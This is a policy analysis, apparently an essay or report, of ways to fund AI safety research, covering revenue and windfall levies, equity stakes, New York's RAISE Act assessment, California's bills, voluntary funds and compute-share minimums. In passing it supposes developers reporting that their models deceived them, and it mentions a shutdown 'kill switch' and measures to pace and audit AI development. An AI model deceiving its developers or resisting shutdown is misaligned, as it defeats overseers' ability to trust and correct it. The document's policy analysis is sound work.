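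Revenue is harder to understate than profit, but a charge on it ignores what the company can afford. A charge of 1 percent of revenue would have taken 12 percent of Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter and made its third-quarter loss 30 percent larger. A reseller that keeps 2 cents of profit on each dollar of sales would lose half its profit. A low rate would hardly threaten a large developer. *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Anthropic should have about $200 billion in cash and short-term investments after its share sale. But Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, mostly on data centers and computing power, and about half of that is due before the end of 2030. A 10 percent charge, or $1.7 billion a quarter at current sales, would leave it less money for those commitments.

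The income could also drop suddenly. Franzen reports that usage-based sales made up 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, and that much of its revenue comes without long-term commitments. A fund that pays researchers for several years at a time would need a reserve.

### AI revenue inside a larger company

Anthropic sells little besides AI, so a levy could apply to all its revenue. Google earns most of its money from advertising, but it also places AI-written answers above its search results, bundles an AI assistant with email and documents, and sells models and computing power to other businesses.

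Suppose advertisers pay $100 for ads on search pages that carry an AI answer. If the law counts all revenue from those pages, the AI revenue is $100. If it allocates revenue by share of computing cost, and the AI answer accounts for 60 percent of that cost, the figure is $60. If it counts only the revenue the AI answer adds, and the same ads brought in $95 before, the figure is $5. Each rule is defensible, but the first counts twenty times as much AI revenue as the third. A tax auditor has no market price to check the figure against, because nobody buys the answer separately.

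A charge on AI products that customers buy separately would be easier to collect, but it would favor Google over Anthropic, since Google can give AI away and earn the money back through ads. A charge on total revenue would avoid that advantage, but a company with $10 billion of AI sales and $300 billion of total sales would owe thirty times as much as a company that sells only AI and has the same AI sales.

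Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *Sharing the Algorithm*, accept that any definition of AI will be contested and suggest letting the Treasury write one and revise it as companies find ways around it. The tax authority could rely on what a company tells shareholders, customers and journalists about its AI. Large buyers could also be required to report their purchases, and a chipmaker that got more than a set share of its revenue from AI companies would itself count as an AI company. These methods would work well for deciding which companies owe a charge. They help much less in working out how much of Google's advertising revenue comes from AI, because a company can tell investors that AI has transformed search without saying how much revenue it added.

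The Tax Foundation notes that Senator Kelly's AI Horizon Fund proposal specifies no tax mechanism and mentions taxes on the AI industry's profits or revenues among several options.

### Taxing a windfall

A windfall is profit beyond what investors needed to justify investing. If a developer's owners would have invested for $10 billion a year and it earns $30 billion, the windfall is $20 billion. A 50 percent tax on the windfall leaves them $20 billion, so they would still have invested. Economists like such taxes for this reason, and the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* acknowledges that a windfall tax would not discourage the use of AI. It adds that windfalls are hard to tax under the current system and that real revenue may be years away.

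A windfall can be hard to tell from the reward for taking a risk. Suppose five developers each invest $20 billion and only one succeeds, returning $100 billion to its investors. Investors as a group have broken even. But if the tax is calculated from the winner's investment and return alone, $80 billion counts as a windfall, and investors who expect this will invest less. The government could fix this by refunding part of the losers' losses, but then the fund would pay out for years before it collected anything.

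*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a private version. AI firms would make a binding promise to give away part of any extremely large profits, and would make it before any of them had a serious prospect of earning such profits. The obligation rises in brackets, like an income tax, but the brackets are fractions of world output. A firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent of anything above that. In the paper's example, a firm that earns $5 trillion in a year when world output is $268 trillion owes about $488 billion.

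World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so the first dollar falls due when a firm's annual profit passes $120 billion.

| Annual profit | Amount owed | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | 0% |
| $136 billion | $160 million | 0.1% |
| $500 billion | $3.8 billion | 0.8% |
| $1.2 trillion | $10.8 billion | 0.9% |
| $2 trillion | $170.8 billion | 8.5% |

The $160 million in the second row is one 2023 forum proposal's estimate of the cost of paying everyone then working on AI safety for a year. Only a handful of companies earn anything like $136 billion, and no specialist AI developer is close. Even before deducting stock pay and donations, Anthropic's operating profit in the third quarter was about 15 percent of revenue, equivalent to $10 billion a year. That profit would have to grow twelvefold before the company owed anything.

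The high threshold is deliberate, because a promise that will probably cost nothing is easier to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a firm has a 1 percent chance of earning those $5 trillion profits from 2060 onward and estimate the expected cost today at about $650 million. That is around 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave away in cash. (The 10 percent discount rate they state gives about $1.1 billion, which does not change the argument much.) They add that directors could lawfully agree to a promise with such a low expected cost, as they do to other corporate giving. But at a 10 percent chance of success, the expected cost would be ten times as high. Investors who pay trillion-dollar prices for AI companies evidently think very large profits are possible, so the promise is more expensive to make now than it was in 2019.

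O'Keefe and colleagues consider the objection that governments should tax windfalls instead. They accept that taxation might be better overall, and that the windfall clause could release firms if the tax and the clause together became too heavy a burden. But they argue that the clause needs the consent of only a few firms rather than a political majority, and that it could spread the money across borders, which national taxes rarely do. They also admit that a firm might avoid paying through accounting tricks or by refusing outright, and that the clause alone could not prevent this.

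The money could fund safety research, since it would go to benefit humanity broadly, "with particular attention towards mitigating any downsides" of the AI that produced it. The larger problem is that a firm would owe the money only after building AI that had transformed the economy, when much of the research should already be finished. A lower threshold would bring payments forward. At 0.001 percent of world output, or $1.2 billion, a developer with $10 billion of profit would owe $88 million at the 1 percent rate, though it would still owe nothing in a year of losses.

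### Paying in shares

Law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in newly issued stock. To give the public a fraction *f* of its stock, a company with *N* shares would have to issue *N* × *f* ÷ (1 − *f*) new ones. A company with 99 million shares would issue 1 million more for a 1 percent stake, or 99 million more for a 50 percent stake. Existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent a smaller part of the company.

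A developer that is losing money can pay a tax in new shares, because it needs no cash to do so. The tax also reaches profits from abroad, since new shares in the parent company dilute both foreign and domestic owners. A private precedent is the 2025 court settlement in which the facial recognition company Clearview AI compensated the people suing it with a 23 percent stake.

A charge paid in equity is also hard to apply to a mixed company such as Alphabet. It could issue shares in the whole company, which would give the public a stake in its advertising too. Or it could move its AI into a subsidiary and issue shares in that, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz warn that this would invite manipulation of the subsidiary's value, because it would have no other outside shareholders to monitor it. For example, Alphabet might have the subsidiary supply AI answers to its search engine at cost, so that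 the subsidiary never made a profit.

### The Sanders bill

U.S. Senator Sanders adapted the idea in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced on June 18, 2026. The bill covers any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from an AI business. That threshold is much lower than press accounts of a tax on the largest AI companies suggest. AI businesses include data centers, chips and other AI hardware, advanced robotics, and the development or sale of models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the New York and California laws.

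Each covered company would issue new shares, in the same mix of classes as its existing ones, until the Treasury held half the company. If it later issued a share to an investor or employee, it would have to issue another to the fund. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, already half owned by the government, raises $10 billion by selling new shares. The government stays at 50 percent, the new investors get about 9 percent, and the earlier private owners fall from 50 percent to about 41. Without the matching rule, the earlier private owners would fall only to about 45 percent, because the government's stake would shrink too.

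The bill deals with companies like Alphabet by breaking them up. The Federal Trade Commission would give each covered company 90 days to separate its AI business from everything else, and the tax would apply only to the separated business. This would avoid annual disputes over revenue, but it would create a much larger one-time dispute over which staff, servers and data belong to the AI business. The bill's definition of an AI data center would not resolve that dispute, because it includes any site above 20 megawatts with sufficiently powerful or liquid-cooled equipment, whatever the equipment does. The separated business also could not belong to any entity in another line of business. Read literally, this would stop Amazon's retail business from holding shares in Anthropic.

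Each year Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value, less administrative costs. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite an estimate of $7 trillion for the public's stake, which implies about $350 billion a year. The money could go toward direct payments or a decent standard of living for everyone, which in the bill includes "a healthy and habitable environment".

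The bill gives no clear source for that much cash. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that before the share sale observers expected Anthropic to be valued at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. Half the company would then be worth $900 billion to $1 trillion, and a 5 percent annual payout would be $45 billion to $50 billion. Dividends could not cover that, because Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at an annual rate and it made an operating loss. Under the bill, no payout shall require the fund to sell shares, but the fund could still choose to sell some or borrow against them. Bearer-Friend and Polcz favored borrowing in their original article and regular sales in their commentary on the bill. Borrowing works only while the shares gain value faster than interest accrues, and selling shares gradually reduces the public's votes.

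The bill does not name safety research as a use of the payout. Congress could try to count it as part of a decent standard of living, since the bill gives only examples of what that includes, but the connection is weak and there would always be another purpose with a stronger claim to the money. Amending the bill to name safety research would be more reliable. At 0.1% of a $350 billion payout, safety research would receive $350 million a year.

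The votes that come with the shares offer a more promising route to funding safety research. A seven-member commission would manage the fund to promote several goals, including public safety, and would place directors on the companies' boards. Those directors could put public safety ahead of profit, so they could press a developer to spend more of its own money on safety research. One commissioner would represent "public safety or national security interests", a broader role than the AI safety seat that The Online Citizen describes. Another would have experience in developing, deploying or governing AI. However, the commission could not use its votes to coordinate the conduct of competing companies, and a rival that objected to a common minimum for safety spending might argue that the minimum broke this rule.

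A levy meant only for research could take a much smaller stake. One percent of a company worth $1.8 trillion is $18 billion. A fund that sold 5 percent of that holding in the first year would have $900 million to spend. The levy would reduce the value of each other shareholder's holding by 1 percent. The fund could act purely as an endowment and not vote its shares.

### The OpenAI Foundation and other voluntary stakes

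OpenAI has already committed equity to a related purpose without a law requiring it. When the company restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit that controls it, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of its equity, then worth about $130 billion. The foundation also received a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. It pledged an initial $25 billion to health and "AI resilience". OpenAI compared resilience to the cybersecurity industry that developed to protect banks, hospitals and power grids. The pledge could therefore fund safety research, but it could also fund tools that help a hospital withstand an AI-assisted attack.

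As an earmark, the pledge is loose. OpenAI announced no timetable and no division between health and resilience, so the pledge does not require any particular amount for resilience by late 2026. The foundation could spend most of the $25 billion on curing diseases and still meet the pledge. The pledge is also a fixed sum, so it would not grow with the value of the foundation's shares. Stan reports that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1 trillion, at which a 26 percent stake would be worth $260 billion before any dilution. Because OpenAI loses money, the foundation would probably have to sell shares, or borrow against them, to pay for large grants.

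A broader voluntary scheme may follow. According to Bearer-Friend and Polcz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders that he agreed in principle with some public ownership, but not 50 percent. Altman and President Trump then indicated that the administration was working on a voluntary mechanism. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect private deals for non-voting shares or a cut of revenue, which companies might offer in exchange for lighter regulation and which a later administration could undo. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the plan has no published terms. Non-voting shares would work well for a research fund if the gift were irrevocable and its purpose fixed in writing.

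### Valuation, dilution and a government that profits from AI

Collecting a levy in shares largely avoids an objection that critics raise to any tax on wealth, that nobody knows what a private company is worth, because 1 percent of a company's shares is 1 percent of the company whatever the price. But the fund needs a valuation once it has to pay out a percentage of its value. The Sanders bill uses market prices where they exist and recent transactions or appraisals where they do not, averaged over the months of a single year. If AI shares halved just after a good year, the fund would owe a payout based on the old price and have to meet it from assets worth half as much. Many university endowments average over several years, and a research fund could average over five.

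Dilution is a more serious objection, because it discourages the people who finance the companies. Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that investors would put less money into AI, but they think the rewards are large enough to keep most of it coming. They also propose a one-time tax that would not give the government a controlling interest, whereas the Sanders bill takes half of every covered company and half of every later issue of shares. *Korinek & Lockwood — Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a summary of the two economists' work, describes public stakes as a way to "capture AI-generated returns without distorting investment". That is true if the government buys its shares at a fair price, or takes them once without warning and investors believe it will never happen again, but not if growing companies can see the tax coming. The owners of a robotics start-up worth $4 billion would lose $2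 billion when its receipts passed $200 million, so they would have good reason to stop at $199 million or sell to a company that had already paid. If the tax took 1 percent instead of half, they would lose $40 million, which would seldom change their plans.

A government could avoid dilution by buying shares with tax revenue. Bloomberg Law's *Alaska Is a Model for Taxing AI as an Extracted Natural Resource* proposes taxing businesses that earn revenue from AI models and investing the money in a national fund, as Alaska does with its oil income. Such a fund would grow much more slowly than one that received shares directly, and the tax would bring back the problem of defining AI revenue. But the fund would pay for itself from the first year and could hold any assets.

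Ownership also gives the state a reason to want AI companies to prosper. If a new safety rule reduced Anthropic's value by 10 percent, a government that owned half the company would lose $90 billion to $100 billion on paper, and about $5 billion a year in payouts. Officials who depended on those payouts might hesitate to approve the rule. Supporters of public ownership reply that government directors would make the companies safer from the inside. The Sanders bill does bar commissioners from owning AI stock, joining an AI company within five years of leaving office, or using the fund to rescue a failing firm. Supporters could add that the corporate income tax already gives the government an interest in every profitable company, but that interest is spread across the economy, while the Sanders fund would hold only AI companies and household payments would come to depend on them.

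The conflict would be stronger for a body that funded safety research, because its own grantees might publish findings that lowered the value of its shares. Such a body needs only the money, so it could largely remove the conflict by selling its AI shares over a few years and buying a broad mix of other investments. Sanders's commission could not do this without giving up the votes that come with the shares, which are one of the bill's main purposes.

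## Assessing developers for the cost of a shared body

An assessment starts from a public body's budget, so nobody has to define profit or value a company, and the income does not fall when token prices drop or a developer loses money. But the charge can cover only the work the law assigns to that body, so it can fund research only if research is part of that work.

### New York's charge on large frontier developers

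From January 1, 2027, the New York State Senate's bill text bars any large frontier developer from building, releasing or running a frontier model even partly in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its "required share" of the cost of oversight. The statement names the developer's owners, offices and contacts. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership or the information in the statement changes. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed these provisions on March 27, 2026, as amendments to the RAISE Act, which she had signed the previous December.

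The money pays for an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. When the act first became law, its sponsors promoted the office as "funded by fees on developers themselves" in a press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

Under the act, the department assesses developers "in pro rata shares" for the direct and indirect operating costs of administering the act. A direct cost would be the salary of someone who reads incident reports, and an indirect cost would be part of the department's rent. The office must accept reports of serious safety incidents, which developers must file within 72 hours. It also receives summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, normally every three months. It keeps a public list of registered developers, can write rules, and must publish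 a report every year from 2028.

The act does not name research as a use of the money, though the money could pay for some of the office's own analysis. The office's annual report must cover the incidents it has reviewed and any other information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. If several developers reported that their models had deceived them, the office could charge developers for an analyst's time spent comparing the cases. It could hardly charge them for a grant to a university laboratory studying how to prevent such deception, because making grants is not one of its duties.

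Other work is harder to classify. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Hochul said the state could investigate safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI systems. The office could probably charge for a survey of existing shutdown methods if it needed the survey to write a reporting rule. Building and testing a new method would be much harder to describe as administering the act.

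### What developers are likely to pay

The office is part of the larger Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The New York State Senate's *Adopted Budget Report* (2026) gives DIGIT $10.4 million for the fiscal year that began in April 2026, about half the $21.2 million the governor requested. The department's acting superintendent, Asrow (2026), told legislators in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* that DIGIT would be a "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance". That job is much broader than enforcing one law on frontier models, so developers should owe only part of the $10.4 million, plus any indirect costs elsewhere in the department.

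If five developers split the whole $10.4 million equally, each would owe $2.08 million, or about 0.003 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. A charge of that size will not change how anyone trains a model. It also would fund little research, even if the law allowed the office to spend it that way.

The budget cut also shows that, even with an assessment, the legislature still decides each year how much the office may spend. It halved the proposed budget even though the state could recover part of it from developers. A research program funded the same way would be subject to the same annual decision.

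DIGIT is still small. Spangler reports that it made its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, in September 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT had opened registration by mid-November. The attorney general's new unit will bring court cases under the act. The assessment probably will not pay for that unit, because the act mentions only the costs of administering its obligations and assigns their assessment to the Department of Financial Services.

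### How to divide the bill

The act does not specify what the shares should be proportional to, and the department does not appear to have published a formula, though it has the power to write one. DWT notes that the act lets the department adopt rules "as needed", whereas California's similar law gives its agency no such broad power.

The choice could change a developer's bill many times over. Suppose the office costs $10 million and three developers must pay for it.

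| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue, including affiliates | $360 billion | $36 billion | $4 billion |
| Frontier models in use | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Bill under equal shares | $3.33 million | $3.33 million | $3.33 million |
| Bill in proportion to revenue | $9 million | $0.9 million | $0.1 million |
| Bill in proportion to models | $3 million | $6 million | $1 million |

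Equal shares are simple, but C would pay ninety times as much as A relative to revenue. Charging by model would roughly match the office's workload, though a developer could cut its bill by counting two models as one. A revenue formula would reflect ability to pay, but it could charge companies for revenue unrelated to AI. The act's $500 million threshold counts the gross revenue of a developer and all its affiliates, from any source. If the department used that figure to set shares, Alphabet's share would depend mostly on its advertising revenue. Some mixture of fixed and revenue-based charges seems fairer than any single formula. For example, a fixed fee of $1 million each, with the other $7 million divided by revenue, would charge A $7.3 million, B $1.63 million and C $1.07 million.

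The department has already done this with cryptocurrency companies. It began licensing them in 2015, but the law at the time had no provision for assessing them, according to Markets Media's *NY Aims to Collect Supervisory Costs from Virtual Currency Firms*. The legislature added one in 2022. The summary of that year's budget bill in LegiScan's *NY A09008* refers to assessments "to defray operating expenses", almost the same phrase as in the RAISE Act. Blockworks' *NY Wants Crypto Startups To Pay 5 Times Per Year for BitLicense* reports that the department then proposed to bill each company four quarterly assessments and a final one each year, scaled to the company's size. If it treats AI developers the same way, the largest will pay the most.

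The assessment secures the office's income, but with so few companies sharing the cost, each developer's bill depends partly on what its rivals do. If five developers each pay $2 million and one leaves New York, the other four must pay $2.5 million each.

### The penalty for not paying

If a developer fails to pay on time, the office may hold a hearing and then charge it "an amount equal to the assessments owed". DWT describes this as recovery of the unpaid assessment. On that reading, a developer that refused to pay a $2 million bill would eventually pay $2 million, with no penalty for the delay. But the amount appears in a list of civil penalties, fees and costs that apply in addition to any other liability, so the developer could owe a further $2 million.

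The act also sets a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, but only for failing to file the disclosure statement or to correct false information in it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but those penalties cover missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements about risk and breaches of a developer's own safety plan, not unpaid assessments.

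The more serious threat is the ban on operating in New York without paying. The act gives no procedure for enforcing the ban, although the attorney general can ask a court under general state law to stop repeated illegal conduct. No large developer is likely to risk its New York business over $2 million. A research levy a hundred times larger would need interest on late payments and an unambiguous penalty. New York's charge would disappear if the federal government succeeded in overriding the act, which DWT considers a likely target for such an attempt.

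### New York's energy research assessment

New York's assessment on gas and electric companies pays for part of the research at the state's energy research authority. The 2026–27 budget bill published by the New York State Senate lets the authority also use the money for energy policy and planning, and for Fuel NY, a program that prepares the state for fuel shortages.

The legislature renews the assessment in the budget each year and has capped both the total and what each company can owe. The cap on the total was around $23 million a year in the early 2020s. Each company can owe at most 1 cent per thousand cubic feet of gas and a hundredth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity, so a household that used 600 kilowatt-hours a month would account for at most 72 cents a year. An earlier version of the measure, summarized in LegiScan's *NY A08808*, also required the authority to refund unused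 money to the companies in proportion to what they had paid.

With a similar clause, the legislature could extend the RAISE Act's charge beyond the department's operating expenses to cover up to $25 million a year of published safety research. Adding DIGIT's whole budget would bring the total to $35.4 million. If five developers split that equally, each would pay $7.08 million, or about 0.01 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue. The department would already have a list of payers and a way to bill them, so collecting the extra money would cost almost nothing.

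The refund rule would need some changes. Suppose the fund collected $25 million, awarded a three-year grant of $15 million and spent $5 million of it in the first year. If "unused" meant unspent, the fund would have to return $20 million and pay the rest of the grant from later assessments. If money promised to a grant counted as used, the fund would return $10 million. The second rule protects long projects and still prevents the fund from accumulating money it has no plan for.

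Utilities are also easier to charge than AI developers, because they cannot move their customers to another state and regulators usually let them recover such costs through their rates. An AI developer could in principle stop serving New York, but it would give up a large market to avoid paying a few million dollars. A New York assessment could therefore reach nearly all the American companies that a federal one would. Most of the benefit would go to people outside the state, since the findings would help developers everywhere. New York legislators might accept that more readily if developers paid for the research than if the state's taxpayers did.

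The state already has a place where some of this research could happen. Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research* describes a new center whose subjects include interpretability, security and keeping AI systems within ethical guidelines. Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, has committed $30 million for its staff and research, and the university hopes for $25 million from the state for a building and equipment. Under this plan, developers would pay nothing. An earmark for the whole center would be too broad. The university's examples of its AI research also include robots for visually impaired people and a framework to reduce clickbait, which are worthwhile projects but would not make a frontier model much less dangerous.

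### The fees in California's SB 1047

California came close to creating a fee-funded AI regulator before New York did. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Early versions of the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. Developers would have certified their compliance to the division each year, and the division would have collected incident reports and issued guidance.

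The division could have charged developers fees, including one for filing a certification. The fees were to cover only the reasonable cost of administering the law, and they would have gone into a dedicated fund. Like New York's assessment, they would have paid for oversight but not research grants. The bill also included plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, that researchers could use for work on safe AI, but the fees were not meant to pay for it.

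Opponents disliked the idea of a new agency with power over a fast-moving technology. In July 2024 Anthropic asked for several amendments, including the removal of the division. The following month the Assembly's appropriations committee approved a version without the division or the fees. That version kept a Board of Frontier Models in another agency and left enforcement to the attorney general. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill in September.

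A year later, California passed SB 53, under which incident reports go to the state's existing Office of Emergency Services. Morrison Foerster points out that the law has no equivalent of New York's disclosure filing. It also has no assessment on developers. It revived the plan for CalCompute but made it depend on money from the state budget.

Most of the argument over the division was about its powers, and the fees disappeared because they had nothing left to fund. A research levy that pays for a new regulator's research program could fail the same way. Giving the money to an existing science agency would avoid that fight but lose the advantage of a regulator that already knows the payers.

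### Paying through appropriations

Congress has so far paid for federal AI testing out of general taxation. For fiscal year 2026, it capped funding for the government's testing center at $10 million, slightly less than New York gave DIGIT. Two bills in 2024, the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act and the House's AI Advancement and Reliability Act, would have given the center a permanent basis in law without making developers pay for it, but neither passed.

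An appropriation has advantages for research. Congress can spend the money on any lawful purpose, including basic science that no current developer needs, and does not have to decide who counts as a developer. An appropriation can also start large, because $500 million is a very small part of the federal budget, whereas five companies might fight an assessment of that size for years. But safety research must compete every year with everything else the government does, and taxpayers cover a cost that developers created.

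Congress requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover most of its budget from the companies it licenses. Congress first approves the commission's spending, and the commission then sets fees to recover the required share. An AI testing center could work the same way, with Congress paying for long-term research and developers paying for tests of their own models. Those who benefit would then roughly be those who pay, because a better testing method helps everyone, while a test of one company's model mainly concerns that company and its customers.

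### The AI Safety Fund

Developers have tried pooling money voluntarily. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. The four companies contributed, along with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The fund gives grants to independent researchers, for example to test whether models can help with biological or cyber attacks. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran the fund until the Forum took over in 2025.

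The fund shows that competing developers can agree on a shared research agenda and pay outsiders to carry it out. Its size is less encouraging, since Anthropic alone, at its third-quarter rate, takes in $10 million of revenue in about 80 minutes, and some of the fund's $10 million came from philanthropists. The sum is small, as we would expect from the public-good argument, but this is weak evidence that developers do not value safety research. They spend much more on their own teams, whose work they control and can keep private.

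Who picks the grants also matters when the industry is involved, especially if the payers' own association manages the fund. The law that creates an assessment can assign that choice to someone other than the payers.

Senator Kelly's AI Horizon Fund, proposed in 2025, would be much larger, but the plan does not yet work as an assessment because it has no fixed budget to divide and no formula for each company's share. Adding safety research to the fund's purposes would be easy in principle, but the research would then share the money with retraining and power lines, which many more voters support.

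### New Zealand's livestock research levy

In 2003 New Zealand's government proposed charging livestock farmers about NZ$8.4 million a year to pay for research into reducing their greenhouse gas emissions, a diffuse, long-term harm. Farming produces about half the country's emissions, and much of that is methane from the digestion of cattle and sheep. The levy was a small charge to fund shared research, much like a low-rate levy on AI developers, and was not meant to make farmers keep fewer animals.

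Farmers called the levy the "fart tax" and marched on Parliament, where an opposition member, Shane Ardern, drove a tractor up the steps. A typical farm would have paid a few hundred dollars a year at most. Many farmers objected to the principle, and some feared that a research levy would lead to a tax on the emissions themselves. Farmers also had little reason to want the research, because lower methane emissions would help the country meet its climate commitments but would not make their milk or wool worth more.

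The government abandoned the levy, and the research went ahead without it. Industry bodies agreed to share the cost with the government through the Pastoral Greenhouse Gas Research Consortium. Several of those bodies got their money from levies on farmers, so farmers still paid for some of the work, but through levies they had voted for. Under New Zealand's Commodity Levies Act of 1990, an industry group can collect a compulsory levy if a majority of the producers who vote support it, both by number and by volume of production. The levy expires after six years unless producers approve it again.

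A vote would work less well for AI than for farming. No single producer can block a levy when tens of thousands of farmers vote, but with five developers, a company with more than half of the industry's revenue could block one alone under the rule on volume. Smaller developers might also vote for any formula that charged the leader most. AI companies could also resist a levy through lobbying. The RAISE Act's sponsors said in their press release that technology lobbyists and investors had spent millions trying to kill or weaken that bill.

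But the threat of a levy may have helped New Zealand get its voluntary agreement. A legislature could use the same threat by letting AI developers deduct gifts to an approved research fund from the levy they owe. Suppose five developers each owe $10 million. Three give the full amount, one gives $5 million and one gives nothing. The government would collect $5 million from the fourth and $10 million from the fifth, bringing the total for research to $50 million. No company could save money by leaving the others to pay, and if all five gave in full, the government would collect nothing.

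## Requiring developers to spend a set share on safety themselves

A government can also leave the money with the developers and require each to spend a minimum share of its research budget or computing power on safety. The developer picks the projects and uses its own staff, who can work on unreleased models that few outsiders see. But the developers do not pool their work, so five of them could each pay for the same experiment.

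Requiring developers to spend a set share of their computing budget on safety can direct far more resources to it than a low-rate levy. Gan reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. A quarter of that is $1.39 billion, about twelve times what a 1 percent charge on the company's revenue would have raised in the same three months, although some of the $1.39 billion would pay for work the company already does.

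### The one-third call and OpenAI's pledge

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; published in *Science* in 2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Bengio and Hinton helped to invent the methods behind today's AI. "Ethical use" is a broad category, so a company could count a project to reduce bias in a hiring tool, which is useful but does little about the risk of losing control of AI.

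The base used to calculate the share matters as much as the percentage. Suppose a developer spends $4 billion a year on computing power for customers, $5 billion on computing power for research and $1 billion on researchers' pay. If it must spend a third of its research budget on safety, it owes $2 billion, which it can split between people and computing power as it chooses. If it must devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, it owes $2.25 billion worth of computing power, even if its safety team has plenty of that and is short of people.

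OpenAI made the best-known voluntary commitment. In July 2023 it announced a new team, Superalignment, to work on superintelligence alignment, meaning research on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this work over four years. The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it excluded computing power OpenAI secured later. For example, a developer that had secured 100 units when it made such a pledge and then used 1,000 units over the four years would owe 20 units, or 2 percent of what it used.

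The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never gave it close to 20 percent. OpenAI later wrote to US senators that the commitment had always covered safety work across the whole company and that it was still honoring it. This claim is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, but outsiders could not check either account because OpenAI had not published a breakdown of its computing power.

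Current spending is well below these figures. Anthropic estimated, using what Gan calls best-effort labels, that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026. Gan also notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, does not specify an amount of computing power for safety research.

### The AI Futures Project's minimum shares

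In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed requiring developers to devote minimum shares of their computing power to particular uses, as one way to slow the most advanced AI. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers had just signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for such a slowdown. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give example minimums of 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for "transparent" safety work. They wrote the proposal in about a week and call it tentative.

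The minimums of 25 percent for safety and 70 percent for serving customers leave at most 5 percent for capability research and everything else, so the rule mainly limits capability research. Most of that limit comes from the customer minimum, because a chip that is answering customers' questions cannot train the next model at the same time. Without the customer minimum, a developer could spend 25 percent on safety and the other 75 percent on making its models more capable.

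Outside auditors with extensive access to the companies would check the shares. The government would meanwhile learn to measure how capable the models are and adjust the minimums to match. Lifland and colleagues suggest a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. They would keep some tests private so that developers could not train for them.

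Lifland and colleagues place the minimums second in a list of four measures. The first is a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by requiring developers to use all their computing power for customers. An alternative to the minimums would let developers automate their research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Their preferred long-term rule is a cap on risk, such as less than a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, with outside assessors judging each company. They would adopt it last because it needs the most preparation and depends on subjective judgments. Compute shares are a cruder measure, but auditors can already count chips.

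Two members of the group published a follow-up in November. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap capability research and set no minimum for safety. They illustrate the change with a hypothetical developer:

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that detect misuse | 4% | 11% |
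| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capability research loses 46 percentage points, and only 7 of them go to other research. Even those 7 might not go to safety, because a cap on one activity does not determine where the freed chips go. A legislature that wants more safety research needs a minimum for it as well as, or instead of, a cap. The example also shows a drafting problem in the August version. If 7 percent of the chips are idle, no developer can give 95 percent to customers and safety, so the law would have to define the shares as percentages of the computing power in use.

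Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the start of very rapid AI self-improvement by a year. They don't expect that to be enough by itself and would use the year to prepare stronger rules.

### Publication instead of a ruling

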